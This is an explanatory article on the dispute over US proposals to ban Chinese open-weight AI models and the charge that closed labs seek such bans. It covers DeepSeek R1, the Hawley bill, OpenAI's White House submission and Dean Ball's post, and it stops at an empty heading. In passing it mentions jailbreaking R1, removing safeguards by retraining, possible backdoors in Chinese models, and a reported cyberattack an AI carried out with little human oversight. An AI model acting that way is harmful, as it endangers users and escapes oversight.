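# Open-source advocates and the charge that bans on Chinese open-weight AI models protect closed labs

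## DeepSeek R1 and the first reactions

Since January 2025, politicians and officials in the United States have proposed or considered bans on AI models that Chinese companies publish for anyone to download. The best-known opponents include the computer scientist Yann LeCun, Clément Delangue of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Several of them say that such bans would shield American companies, above all OpenAI and Anthropic, from cheaper rivals, and that those companies seek the bans or exploit them. The dispute over Chinese models began in earnest with R1, which the Chinese startup DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. LeCun was already making the charge against the American companies in 2023, when the rules at issue had little to do with China.

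### Open-weight models, closed models and regulatory capture

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers (its parameters, or weights) set during training, plus some code to run it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes that file. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) defines an open-weight model as one that anyone can download, run on their own computers, study and modify. The developer may still keep the training data and training code private. Strictly speaking, such a model is not open source, though LeCun, Delangue and most journalists call it that.

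The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so customers can use the model only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. OpenAI and Anthropic, which people in this dispute call closed labs, sell mainly closed models. They earn money from subscriptions and from fees based on how much text a model reads or writes. Open-weight developers have a harder time earning money because any competitor with enough hardware can host the same weights and charge less. They can still run a paid service, as DeepSeek does, or use a free model to draw customers to another business. Chinese developers have tried several such strategies, but Stanford HAI considers their long-term viability uncertain. Free models of similar quality also limit what closed labs can charge.

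Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The smaller or newer model gains some of the older one's skill without the full cost of developing it. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models, so distillation has become a grievance for the closed labs.

Regulatory capture occurs when public rules are bent to serve the firms they should govern. A ban on Chinese models does not fit this definition well, because it would restrict OpenAI's rivals but not OpenAI. A closer term is regulatory self-dealing, in which a firm seeks rules that hurt its competitors and argues that they serve the public interest. The accusers mostly call both "capture".

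In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how rules of this sort find support, using the example of laws in parts of the United States that stopped shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists backed the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained from them because their legal competitors had to close that day. The Baptists supplied the public argument, and politicians could please both groups with one vote. People often use Yandle's idea to expose bootleggers, but it also limits what an accuser can infer. A firm may profit from a rule that other people want for good reasons, so its profit doesn't refute those reasons or show that it lobbied for the rule.

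### What DeepSeek released, and why it caused alarm

DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT License, a standard licence that lets people use, change and sell software with almost no conditions. The company explicitly invited others to distil R1 and make money from the results. It also released six smaller models that it had distilled from R1, two of them built on Llama, Meta's open-weight model family. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek described it as on par with o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had introduced four months earlier.

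*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's method in some detail. DeepSeek started with V3, a general-purpose model it had released in December 2024, and trained it by reinforcement learning, which is learning from trial and reward. The model produced 16 answers to each question. Software scored each one by comparing the final answer with the known solution or by running the model's code against tests. To decide how strongly to encourage or discourage an answer, the researchers subtracted the group's average score from the answer's score and divided by the group's standard deviation, so each answer was judged only against others to the same question. They gave the model no human examples of worked reasoning at this stage. Its accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, a demanding American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This first version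 wrote poorly and mixed English with Chinese, so the team added conversational examples and further rounds of training to produce R1, which scored 79.8%.

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) classes R1 as open-weight and not truly open source because DeepSeek did not release the training data, but credits the company with sharing more about its training than was usual. The paper puts V3's reported training cost at about $5.6 million, a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. That figure caused much of the fall in the markets, and people often mistakenly attributed it to R1. DeepSeek calculated it without the cost of the research and failed experiments that preceded the final training run.

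On Monday 27 January, investors sold technology shares heavily. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, lost $593 billion in market value, according to ThePrint. Stanford HAI calls it the largest single-day loss of any company in US stock market history. *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (Hetzner, 2025) explains the panic. Investors had assumed that only a handful of companies could afford to build leading models, and that these companies would recover their spending by charging for closed models. If a Chinese startup could match them cheaply and give the result away, both assumptions looked weak, as did the assumption that AI developers would need ever more of Nvidia's best chips at full price.

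U.S. officials also had reasons to worry. The United States had barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to China, and DeepSeek had trained V3 on the H800, a weaker chip. The week R1 was released, the new Trump administration presented Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure meant to secure American dominance. The Daily Beast reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, urged people not to panic. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill against Chinese AI within days.

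Much of the early alarm conflated two products with different risks, DeepSeek's app and the downloadable R1 weights. The app, which reached the top of Apple's App Store, sends whatever a user types to DeepSeek, and the company stored that data on servers in China under its privacy policy. A company that runs R1 on its own machines, or rents it from an American host, keeps its prompts away from DeepSeek. A government can therefore address the data problem by restricting the app without restricting the weights.

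The weights have risks of their own. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that users could "jailbreak" R1 (trick it into giving dangerous instructions) and that anyone could weaken a public model's built-in safeguards by retraining it.

OpenAI also complained that DeepSeek had used o1's outputs in breach of OpenAI's terms, Meyer (2025) reported in *Reliable ‘reasoning’ AI agents may be just around the corner*. In a revised version of their paper, Guo and colleagues wrote that they had trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books. They said some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly, but they denied including such text on purpose. Their denial concerns the first stage of training, and people can still dispute how much of DeepSeek's success depended on OpenAI's models.

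### LeCun's reading of R1 and his charge of 2023

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, responded on 24 January, before the sell-off. Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) preserves the full post. LeCun told readers who thought China was surpassing the United States that they were misreading events, and that "Open source models are surpassing proprietary ones." He wrote that DeepSeek had benefited from open research and from tools such as PyTorch and Llama, both from Meta, and had added new ideas that everyone could now benefit from because it had published them. After markets fell, he called the sell-off a "major misunderstanding", according to Capacity Media's *Meta’s AI chief*.

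LeCun had a point about the borrowing. Stanford HAI notes that many Chinese labs first built on Llama and its architecture. But "surpassing" was too strong, because DeepSeek claimed only parity with o1, and OpenAI had by then announced a successor. LeCun was also praising the strategy of his employer, Meta, which had spent heavily on models it gave away. R1 was the best publicity so far for that approach.

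His hostility to the closed labs went back to an argument about safety. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate to consider licences for the most capable AI models. Altman told lawmakers that OpenAI did not want to slow down startups or open-source projects, but added, "We still need them to comply with things" (Fortune, 2023). Over the following months several eminent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warned that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe.

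LeCun answered on 29 October 2023 in a post that DailyAI reproduced. He accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He said Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition, but he did not accuse the two scientists of seeking profit. In Yandle's terms, the scientists were the Baptists and the executives were the bootleggers. China came up only in his forecast that, if regulation killed open-source AI, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control what people read and see. He repeated the charge against Anthropic in November 2025.

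The most damaging evidence for the charge in 2023 came from OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, had said it would soon be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing powerful AI was a mistake, but he conceded that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He was openly admitting a commercial motive for keeping OpenAI's own models closed, but a company can keep its models closed without asking the state to forbid others from publishing theirs. Altman's licensing proposal comes closer to what LeCun alleged, since a licence would burden a small open project more than OpenAI.

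LeCun's account also left out critics who had no model to sell. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group that had long criticised Meta's social media business, called it "completely irresponsible" to deploy open models to the public without guardrails (Fortune, 2023). Carlton's objection does not depend on whether OpenAI would gain from it.

### Delangue and Hugging Face

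Delangue had been watching Chinese developers for some time before R1. Hugging Face hosts models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, so he could see how quickly Chinese models were improving. In a post on the site on 2 December 2024, he predicted that China would start to lead the AI race in 2025 as a result of leading in open source (clem, 2024).

Delangue had some reservations about this. In a French podcast at about the same time, covered in ITdaily's *Hugging Face concerned about ‘censored’ Chinese open source models*, he warned developers about building applications on Chinese models. A DeepSeek model of the time would start writing a history of the 1980s, then refuse to continue when Tiananmen Square came up. Delangue said that if China became by far the strongest country in AI, it could spread "certain cultural aspects that the Western world may not want to see spread". He wanted AI to be spread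 across many countries, without one or two far ahead of the rest.

Censorship of this kind can be a filter in the app or a behavior that the model learned in training. Only the learned behavior remains when a user downloads the weights, and the user can try to remove it with further training. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to remove propaganda and answer questions on subjects that Beijing censors. Access to the weights also lets malicious users remove a model's safeguards.

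After R1, Delangue publicly emphasized the danger less and the lesson more. He told The New York Times, as quoted by Open Source Ecology, that in a technology race "the best way to compete is to share code". Within about a week of the release, his company's engineers had begun Open-R1, an attempt to rebuild the parts DeepSeek had withheld so that anyone could reproduce the whole process. One of them, Elie Bakouch, disputed DeepSeek's description of R1 as open source, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face wants to reverse-engineer DeepSeek’s R1 reasoning model* (2025).

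Open-R1 was also a check on DeepSeek's honesty, at a time when some Americans were calling the low cost a fabrication. Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's co-founder and chief science officer, told Tech Brew (2025) in March that the team had set out to test the company's claims and "pretty quickly we saw that, yeah, they are true". Wolf was talking about how the model worked, and Open-R1 could not verify what DeepSeek had spent.

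Wccftech's *The U.S. Will Be 'Cooked' in the AI Industry* (2025) reported that by September Delangue was warning that the United States would fall behind if its labs continued to keep their science to themselves. His company, Hugging Face, had an interest in that message because its business depends on people sharing and using open models. Chinese companies were releasing many of them on its site. Baidu released nothing there in 2024 but more than 100 models and other open releases in 2025, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"*.

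### Andreessen Horowitz

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of a16z and an informal adviser to Trump, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a space race. That remark is easy to quote against his other one, that R1 was one of the most impressive breakthroughs he had ever seen and, as open source, "a profound gift to the world".

The two remarks fit a position he had held since 2023. In an essay that June, he argued that big AI companies must not be allowed to use "incorrect claims of AI risk" to win a government-protected cartel, as quoted in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, and he drew on Yandle's idea of Baptists and bootleggers. He also wanted open-source AI to spread without barriers. Yet the essay treated China as a rival and set the global dominance of Western AI as the goal. R1 helped open-source AI spread but threatened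 that dominance.

His partners emphasized the threat from China more as 2025 went on. In October, Anjney Midha, then a general partner at a16z, told a conference in Riyadh that among the most powerful open models "it's really China's game right now", and that this was not looking great for the United States and its allies (Nolan, 2025). He made an exception for Mistral, a French developer in which a16z had invested. The next month, Fortune (2025) described an a16z report that put China ahead of the United States in downloads of open models.

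Midha called for more American open-weight models. He credited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan with clearing the way for them, opposed a patchwork of state AI laws that would take up researchers' time, and predicted a wave of American releases within three to five months. After R1, Altman had admitted that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about openness, and in August 2025 the company released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. They were cheaper alternatives to its best models, which stayed closed.

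Ben Horowitz, the firm's other founder, blamed American policy. According to *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a16z's own summary of an interview, he argued that the Biden administration treated AI like the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime atomic bomb programme, and favoured closed models while Chinese developers won over the world's open-source users. The summary says DeepSeek is inside "every major US company and university lab", which is surely an exaggeration. Its more serious claim is that weights encode values, so the country whose models run on billions of devices will shape how those devices handle questions about Tiananmen Square or free speech.

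Delangue had said much the same in 2024. A senator who wanted a ban could have agreed with both of them about the problem, but not about the remedy. Horowitz thought Chinese models had spread because American policy kept American work closed. On that view, a ban would remove the Chinese weights without replacing them.

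## The Hawley bill and OpenAI's request for restrictions in 2025

On 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (S. 321). The bill would ban Chinese AI models and stop Americans from sending AI technology to China, doing AI research with Chinese organisations and investing in some Chinese companies.

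Senator Josh Hawley presented the bill as a response to DeepSeek, which his office called a "data-harvesting, low-cost AI model" in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025). He said that "every dollar and gig of data that flows into Chinese AI" would ultimately be used against the United States. According to the Latin Times, he also called it "insane" that the country let tech giants like Microsoft help China develop DeepSeek and other AI. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor at the time, so Hawley was unlikely to be acting for the closed labs.

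His argument about dollars and data fits DeepSeek's app and its paid service, but not the free weights.

### What the bill would ban

The bill's definitions are very wide. "Artificial intelligence technology or intellectual property" covers anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, including chips, operating systems and cloud-computing services. Hawley took the definition of "artificial intelligence" from a 2019 defence law and added to it. His last addition covers any software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions" or "collect data or observations", which describes most computer programs. He set no threshold of size, ability or danger, and made no exception for open-source software or published research.

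The drafting also looks hasty. Section 2 refers to another section for the definition of "Chinese entity of concern", but that section defines only "entity of concern".

Section 3 of the bill would ban imports of AI technology "developed or produced" in China and exports of AI technology to China, starting 180 days after enactment. Section 4 would add a chapter to the federal criminal code. Americans could not intentionally do AI research in China, or for or with an entity of concern, a category that includes every Chinese university, research institute and company. They also could not transfer information about AI research to or from China.

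Section 5, on investment, is narrower than the rest. Starting a year after enactment, it would bar Americans from knowingly holding a stake in, or lending to, a Chinese organisation that works on AI if that organisation also helps China put civilian technology to military use, helps develop surveillance, or is "implicated in human rights abuses".

Each section of the bill has its own penalties. For the trade ban, Hawley used those of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the U.S. Code, an individual convicted of violating that law faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The law also allows a civil fine, which is set out in the *2019 US Code*.

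| Part of the bill | Criminal penalties | Civil penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3: imports and exports | For wilful violations, up to 20 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million, or both | Up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater; no need to prove wilfulness |
| Section 4: research and transfers of research | Fines of up to $1 million for an individual and $100 million for an organisation; loss of federal contracts, grants and licences; no prison term | Fines of the same size, plus triple damages |
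| Section 5: investment and lending | Those of the main US sanctions law, up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations | Those of the same sanctions law |

Hawley's bill would add the offence in section 4 to the list of aggravated felonies in immigration law, so a permanent resident convicted of it could face deportation as well as a fine.

### A developer who downloads R1

Suppose the bill became law, the 180 days passed, and an American developer then downloaded R1's weights and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on a company's documents.

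Section 3 is the main concern for a developer who downloads R1. R1 is plainly AI technology that a Chinese company developed, but it is less clear that a download is an "importation into the United States". Hawley defined "export" by reference to the 2018 law but left "import" undefined. If the file came from a server in Virginia, the developer could argue that somebody else had imported it. The government would have an easier case if the file came from a server in China.

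To send the developer to prison, a prosecutor would also have to prove wilfulness. American courts generally take that to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, so knowing that R1 is Chinese would not be enough. A civil fine needs no such proof, so the Commerce Department could fine a developer who had never heard of the law. The maximum fine would be $300,000, because the weights cost nothing and the alternative limit, twice the value of the transaction, would therefore be zero.

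The fine-tuning is probably legal. Section 4 would apply to it only if the developer worked in China or worked for or with a Chinese organisation. But the same section's rule on transfers is vaguer. It covers information "relating to research" that moves directly from an entity of concern, and a prosecutor might try to apply it to weights or a technical paper that came from DeepSeek's own page. A conviction would bring a fine but no prison term. If the developer then published the fine-tuned model, people in China could download it, so the export ban in section 3 might also apply.

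The claim about 20 years in prison spread from 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek*. It states the maximum penalty fairly, with two qualifications. The article refers to someone who "knowingly downloads" a Chinese model, whereas the bill requires wilfulness, and a court would have to accept that downloading is importing. Other outlets were less precise. Neowin's *EFF responds to Republican bill that could jail citizens for downloading DeepSeek* extended the penalty to people who merely use Chinese models, though section 3 would not stop anyone from running a copy downloaded before the ban began. TechInformed (2025) listed the 20 years beside fines of $100 million for companies, which belong to section 4. CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that experts thought the government unlikely to enforce the law against ordinary Americans, but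 a startup with a product built on R1 could hardly rely on that.

### The bill's critics

Ben Brooks, a fellow at Harvard, called the bill "easily the most aggressive legislative action on AI" to date and said it "would actually kill open-source", TechInformed reported. Brooks was previously head of public policy at Stability AI, which is known for its open-weight image models. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told 404 Media that the bill was "a broad attack on the very idea of scientific dialogue" with China about AI. He thought its wording was vague enough to punish researchers who post papers online "knowing they will be downloaded by people in China", according to CoinGeek.

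Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, explain how the bill would harm open-source software. They counted the lines of code that a sample of American, Chinese and European organisations contributed each day to the main AI software projects. Engineers at Chinese companies and universities had helped to write PyTorch, NumPy and vLLM, which AI developers everywhere depend on. An American company would have to keep the Chinese contributions out of its products. Gupta and Reddie doubt that this is possible, since government and industry still struggle to trace where their code comes from, four years after Washington began to require inventories of software components. They also expect the bill's export rules to be a problem for anyone who publishes code, because a download by a Chinese organisation would count as an export. Startups and university laboratories, unlike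 large corporations, often could not afford to control who downloads their work.

Parts of their case are weaker. They describe section 5 as a blanket ban on investment that would end the work of American corporate laboratories in China, such as Microsoft Research Asia. But section 5 has the further tests about the military, surveillance and human rights, and section 4 is the part that would stop Americans from doing AI research there. They also note that 19% of American AI publications have a Chinese co-author while only 10% of Chinese ones have an American co-author, and infer that Americans seek out collaboration more. But both figures should include the same joint papers, so the gap probably means only that China publishes about twice as many papers.

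Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, came closest to the charge that LeCun had made in 2023. Neowin reported that Walsh worried about open development "outside the proprietary systems of the Big Tech incumbents" and pointed out that the government had previously argued that publishing something online counts as exporting it. Walsh told reporters that limits on publishing AI research would "further solidify the dominance of proprietary AI over open or academic research", according to CoinGeek. The reasoning is sound, because a company that keeps its weights and methods private has little to publish and so little to fear from an export ban. But Walsh was describing what the bill would do, and did not allege that closed labs had asked for it.

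There is also no sign that a closed lab backed the bill. Hawley's announcement named no company as a supporter, and the import ban would have hurt OpenAI too, since ChatGPT almost certainly runs on PyTorch and similar tools. Paul Triolo, a consultant who advises companies on China, told reporters that the proposal was "not realistic". Of the people who later led the fight against a ban, LeCun does not seem to have commented publicly on this bill, and the press coverage quoted neither Delangue nor anyone at a16z. Open-source campaigners did speak up, including Amanda Brock of OpenUK, who told TechInformed that she opposed the bill and favoured global collaboration.

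They may not have needed to fight the bill very hard. President Trump had told a reporter that DeepSeek was not a national security threat and called it "a very good development", as quoted by the Internet Governance Project, a Georgia Tech research group that opposes most restrictions on digital trade. The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee and went no further. LegiScan, which tracks legislation, lists one sponsor and no amendments, and in September 2026 the American Institute of Physics still listed no cosponsors and no action after the day of introduction. The bill lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027.

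### OpenAI's submission to the White House

OpenAI made its own request for restrictions six weeks after Hawley's bill. The White House had invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and on 13 March 2025 OpenAI (2025) sent a 15-page reply signed by Chris Lehane, its vice president of global affairs.

Lehane wrote that R1 mattered less for its abilities than for what it showed about the competition with China, and that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He compared DeepSeek to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that Washington had spent years trying to keep out of Western networks. He argued that it was risky to build critical infrastructure on DeepSeek's models because the Chinese Communist Party could compel the company to "manipulate its models to cause harm". He called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", but gave no evidence that the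 state subsidised or controlled it. He said its users gave up privacy and security because Chinese law obliged the company to hand over their data. He also said, linking to a blog post by the network company Cisco, that DeepSeek's models were more likely than others to explain how to commit identity fraud and steal intellectual property.

The restrictions take up very little of the document. They are part of an export-control proposal that builds on the Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could obtain advanced American chips. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but admit more countries to Tier I, which would include American allies and other countries that committed to "democratic AI principles" and posed little risk of passing American technology to China. China and a few countries aligned with it would make up Tier III.

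OpenAI made two requests that bear on Chinese technology in Tier I countries:

- American diplomats should "coordinate global bans on CCP-aligned AI infrastructure, including Huawei chips".
- Security requirements for data centres "could include" a ban on the use of Chinese-made equipment and "models that violate user privacy and create security risks", with the theft of intellectual property as an example.

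Only the data-centre proposal mentions models, and its grammar leaves unclear whether it covers all Chinese models, on the assumption that they all violate privacy, or only those that do. Its place in the document narrows it considerably, because Lehane listed it among conditions for protecting the American technology "needed to operate data centers in Tier I countries", beside rules on cybersecurity and corporate ownership. On that reading, a country that wanted easy access to American chips would have to keep certain Chinese models out of the data centres that used those chips. Lehane did not ask Congress in the document to punish Americans for downloading R1.

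Many readers took OpenAI's request as a call for a general ban. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* reported that OpenAI wanted to keep DeepSeek out of governments, militaries and intelligence services, but OpenAI's proposals did not include this. The fullest reply was the Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025), which called the request protectionism in "democratic garb" and said OpenAI used alignment with democratic values to mean "using our product". It quoted an online commenter who accused Altman of wanting an American "Great Firewall" to stop people from running foreign open-source code on their own computers. That accusation goes well beyond what Lehane wrote.

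The Internet Governance Project had a stronger case when it complained that OpenAI had conflated DeepSeek's downloadable model with its China-based service. OpenAI's point about Chinese demands for user data applies only to the service, but its point about manipulation could also apply to the model. DeepSeek can't alter a copy that someone has already downloaded, but it could in principle train a hidden fault into the next model before publishing it.

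The reply flatly denied, without evidence, that DeepSeek was state-subsidised or that the state controlled its use. On this point it was as poorly supported as OpenAI's claims. It also claimed that no major Chinese breach of American national security had ever relied on Chinese-owned apps or equipment. Even if that is true, it is weak evidence about models that hardly anyone outside China was using a year earlier.

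OpenAI did little to hide its commercial interest. Lehane proposed that export policy consider the "Total Addressable Market", a phrase from investor presentations, and seek to "maximally expand democratic AI systems' market share" in Tier I countries. In the same document, he asked for relief from the 781 state AI bills he counted and for freedom to train models on copyrighted work. The Internet Governance Project found it hypocritical to praise free markets while asking the government to exclude a competitor.

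The submission is good evidence of regulatory self-dealing, because OpenAI asked for rules that would hurt a cheaper rival and gave national security as the reason. But it is poor evidence of a campaign against open models in general. Lehane called the choice between open and closed AI a false one, wrote that "we need both", and wanted open models to be readily available to developers in friendly countries. In August OpenAI released two open models of its own, and in 2026 it signed an open letter against regulating open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. These positions are all compatible with preferring that open models come from America.

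### The restrictions that officials drafted and dropped

Some Trump administration officials were meanwhile working on their own restrictions. This work became public only in 2026, when Axios published *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, which relied on unnamed sources. The White House and the Commerce Department did not respond to Axios' questions.

The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI labs on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Axios wrote that this would effectively cut off American access to their models. However, the list controls what Americans send to an organisation, not what they download from it. Much of the effect would probably have come from company lawyers advising against any dealings with a listed lab. In the summer of 2025, Commerce also circulated draft rules that would have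 used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-weight models directly.

The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. Few hosts could honestly guarantee the security of any software, so the order might have worked much like a ban for anyone who rented R1 from an American cloud provider. It would not have affected people who ran the weights on their own machines. The mildest idea was a public advisory from the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office about threats from Chinese labs, which would have discouraged companies from using the models without forbidding it.

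Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation killed all four. Axios names Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, as a key voice on that side.

One of the sources, whom Axios describes as close to the administration, also said that leading AI labs or their allies came to officials every three to five months with an idea to ban open-source models. If this is accurate, the lobbying went well beyond OpenAI's public submission. But Axios does not name the labs, and "or their allies" could include people no lab had sent. The source also criticized the restrictions, warning that they would have a chilling effect on American companies that rely on Chinese models. Axios does not report that any of the four drafts began with a lab's request.

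### LeCun's charge against Anthropic

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a large cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, responded by calling for tougher regulation of AI. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun objected that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to scare people into rules that would shut out open-source competitors. David Sacks had already accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

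Anthropic argued that the attack showed a serious and growing danger that the public and other defenders needed to know about. The report was an odd basis for a case against open models because, by Anthropic's own account, the attackers had used Claude, its closed model, which made the report embarrassing for the company. Murphy was asking for regulation of AI in general, and a law written in response to this attack would have applied to Anthropic first. The Decoder's account includes no evidence from LeCun that the findings were wrong.

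He had better grounds to worry about the kind of law that might follow. A duty to monitor users might leave no legal way to publish open weights, because the developer of an open-weight model can't see who is running it. Anthropic could comply at modest cost, since it can watch for suspicious use of Claude and close accounts. This would be true even if Anthropic had published its report for the reasons it gave.

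## The 2026 ban debate and the accusations against OpenAI and Anthropic

The restrictions that officials had drafted and dropped in 2025 came back into discussion in July 2026, after the Beijing startup Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot put K3 online on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Before that date, officials were discussing sanctions and Sacks was accusing the closed labs of wanting the government to remove their competition.

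### Kimi K3 and the measures officials weighed

K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Interconnects' *Kimi K3* ranked K3 third overall, behind those two, and estimated that the gap between open and closed models had shrunk to three to five months, from six to nine. But the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put K3 at least four months behind and probably six, and complained that journalists had declared the end of America's lead based on one ranking. Even on his estimate, companies would soon be able to download a model about as good as the best that OpenAI and Anthropic had sold at the start of the year.

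The administration had also changed since 2025. Axios reported that Krishnan, who had helped stop the earlier drafts, had left, and that national security hawks had become more vocal as fears about AI-assisted cyberattacks increased. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. Zvi thought distillation had clearly contributed to the model and Interconnects thought its contribution was small at most, but neither believed that it explained the model.

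The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises The New York Times's account of the government's plans, which is the fullest available. Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles spent weeks debating how far to intervene. Five of the newspaper's sources said the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese developers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. Officials also discussed which models federal agencies could use and whether the Commerce Department should write new rules.

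These measures would have affected American users very differently:

- A procurement rule would bind federal agencies and perhaps their contractors, and leave everyone else alone.
- A ban on cloud companies could reach most startups, because K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and few of them own the hardware to run it. Much would depend on whether hosting a free model counts as doing business with its developer.
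- Sanctions would probably end American use of Moonshot's paid service. Lawyers would then have to argue about whether they also covered a free download.
- The Entity List might do little directly. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is on the list, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) acknowledges that the weights of its newest model are publicly available.

One of Axios' unnamed sources expected procurement rules, threats to use the Entity List and public pressure on American companies, a "slower and more durable" approach than a ban. Another described a push to publicise possible backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to gain access or control) in Chinese models.

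### Dean Ball's prediction

Dean Ball had described much the same strategy on X on Friday 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced K3. Ball had joined OpenAI that month as its head of strategic futures. He had worked in the Trump White House, where he helped write the AI Action Plan.

Most of Ball's post, which Zvi reproduces, was about other things. Ball praised K3 and said distillation could not explain away its performance. He argued that open-weight models discourage investment in AI, and that a world dominated by them would probably end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public utility. His fifth point caused most of the controversy. He guessed the administration would eventually realise that its best strategy was "to create large amounts of regulatory risk" around the use of Chinese open-weight models.

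Ball said the government could do this without a ban, by directing every agency to issue "soft law", or guidance short of a binding rule, to create FUD (fear, uncertainty and doubt). His example was a Federal Reserve bulletin warning of possible backdoors, which "needn't be that well justified". Banks and other regulated companies would then avoid Chinese models without being ordered to. He added that the government probably shouldn't frighten the largest cloud companies out of hosting the models, because startups would turn to less trustworthy hosts. He ended, "I'd assume they will do some version of this."

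Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball*. On Sunday he wrote that "the weaponization of regulatory uncertainty as a competitive tool should be completely unacceptable". LeCun and Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, also objected, according to a TechCrunch article summarised in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strategy lead pushes for regulatory pressure on Chinese open-weight models* (2026). StationLM's *The AI Daily Brief* gives the article's title as "OpenAI is scared of open-weight models. Should the US be?" and reports that LeCun objected partly to the idea that releasing open models is dumping, or selling below cost to drive out competitors.

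Over the weekend Ball wrote that he had not meant to recommend "ill-justified soft-law discouragement" of Chinese models. He also told Sacks that the Pentagon, several other departments and Congress had already blocked their employees from using Chinese AI, and that this had sent a message to regulated firms. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, called Ball the AI industry's "supreme village idiot" and objected that Congress had restricted only some uses of DeepSeek, by an ordinary law that allowed waivers. Both Ball and OpenAI said Ball's comments did not represent the company's position.

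Several outlets nevertheless reported Ball's prediction as a demand. it-daily ran the headline *OpenAI Executive Demands Barriers for Chinese Model Kimi K3*, and Shopifreaks wrote that Ball had argued for the strategy and then "retracted the claim". His words don't support either version. "I would guess" and "I'd assume" express a forecast, and someone promoting a policy would be unlikely to volunteer that its justification could be thin.

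Still, Ball's critics had some reason to be suspicious. He called the strategy the administration's "best", gave tips on how to carry it out and wrote of a "happy middle ground", but didn't say in the original post that he disapproved. OpenAI would also gain if the strategy worked. Weber and Renbarger (2026), in *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI*, conveyed the ambiguity by writing that he "expected (wanted?)" it.

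His wider views don't fit neatly on either side. Interconnects describes him as personally supportive of open models, and in 2024 he argued that the United States needed to lead in open-source AI. After the row, he wrote that frontier models were nearing the point where publishing their weights would be too dangerous without a major breakthrough in safety. He also said that hostility towards him as an OpenAI employee had made it impossible to keep thinking aloud on X. The post plausibly shows how one OpenAI strategist saw the politics, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI had asked the government for anything.

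### The case that the labs sought restrictions

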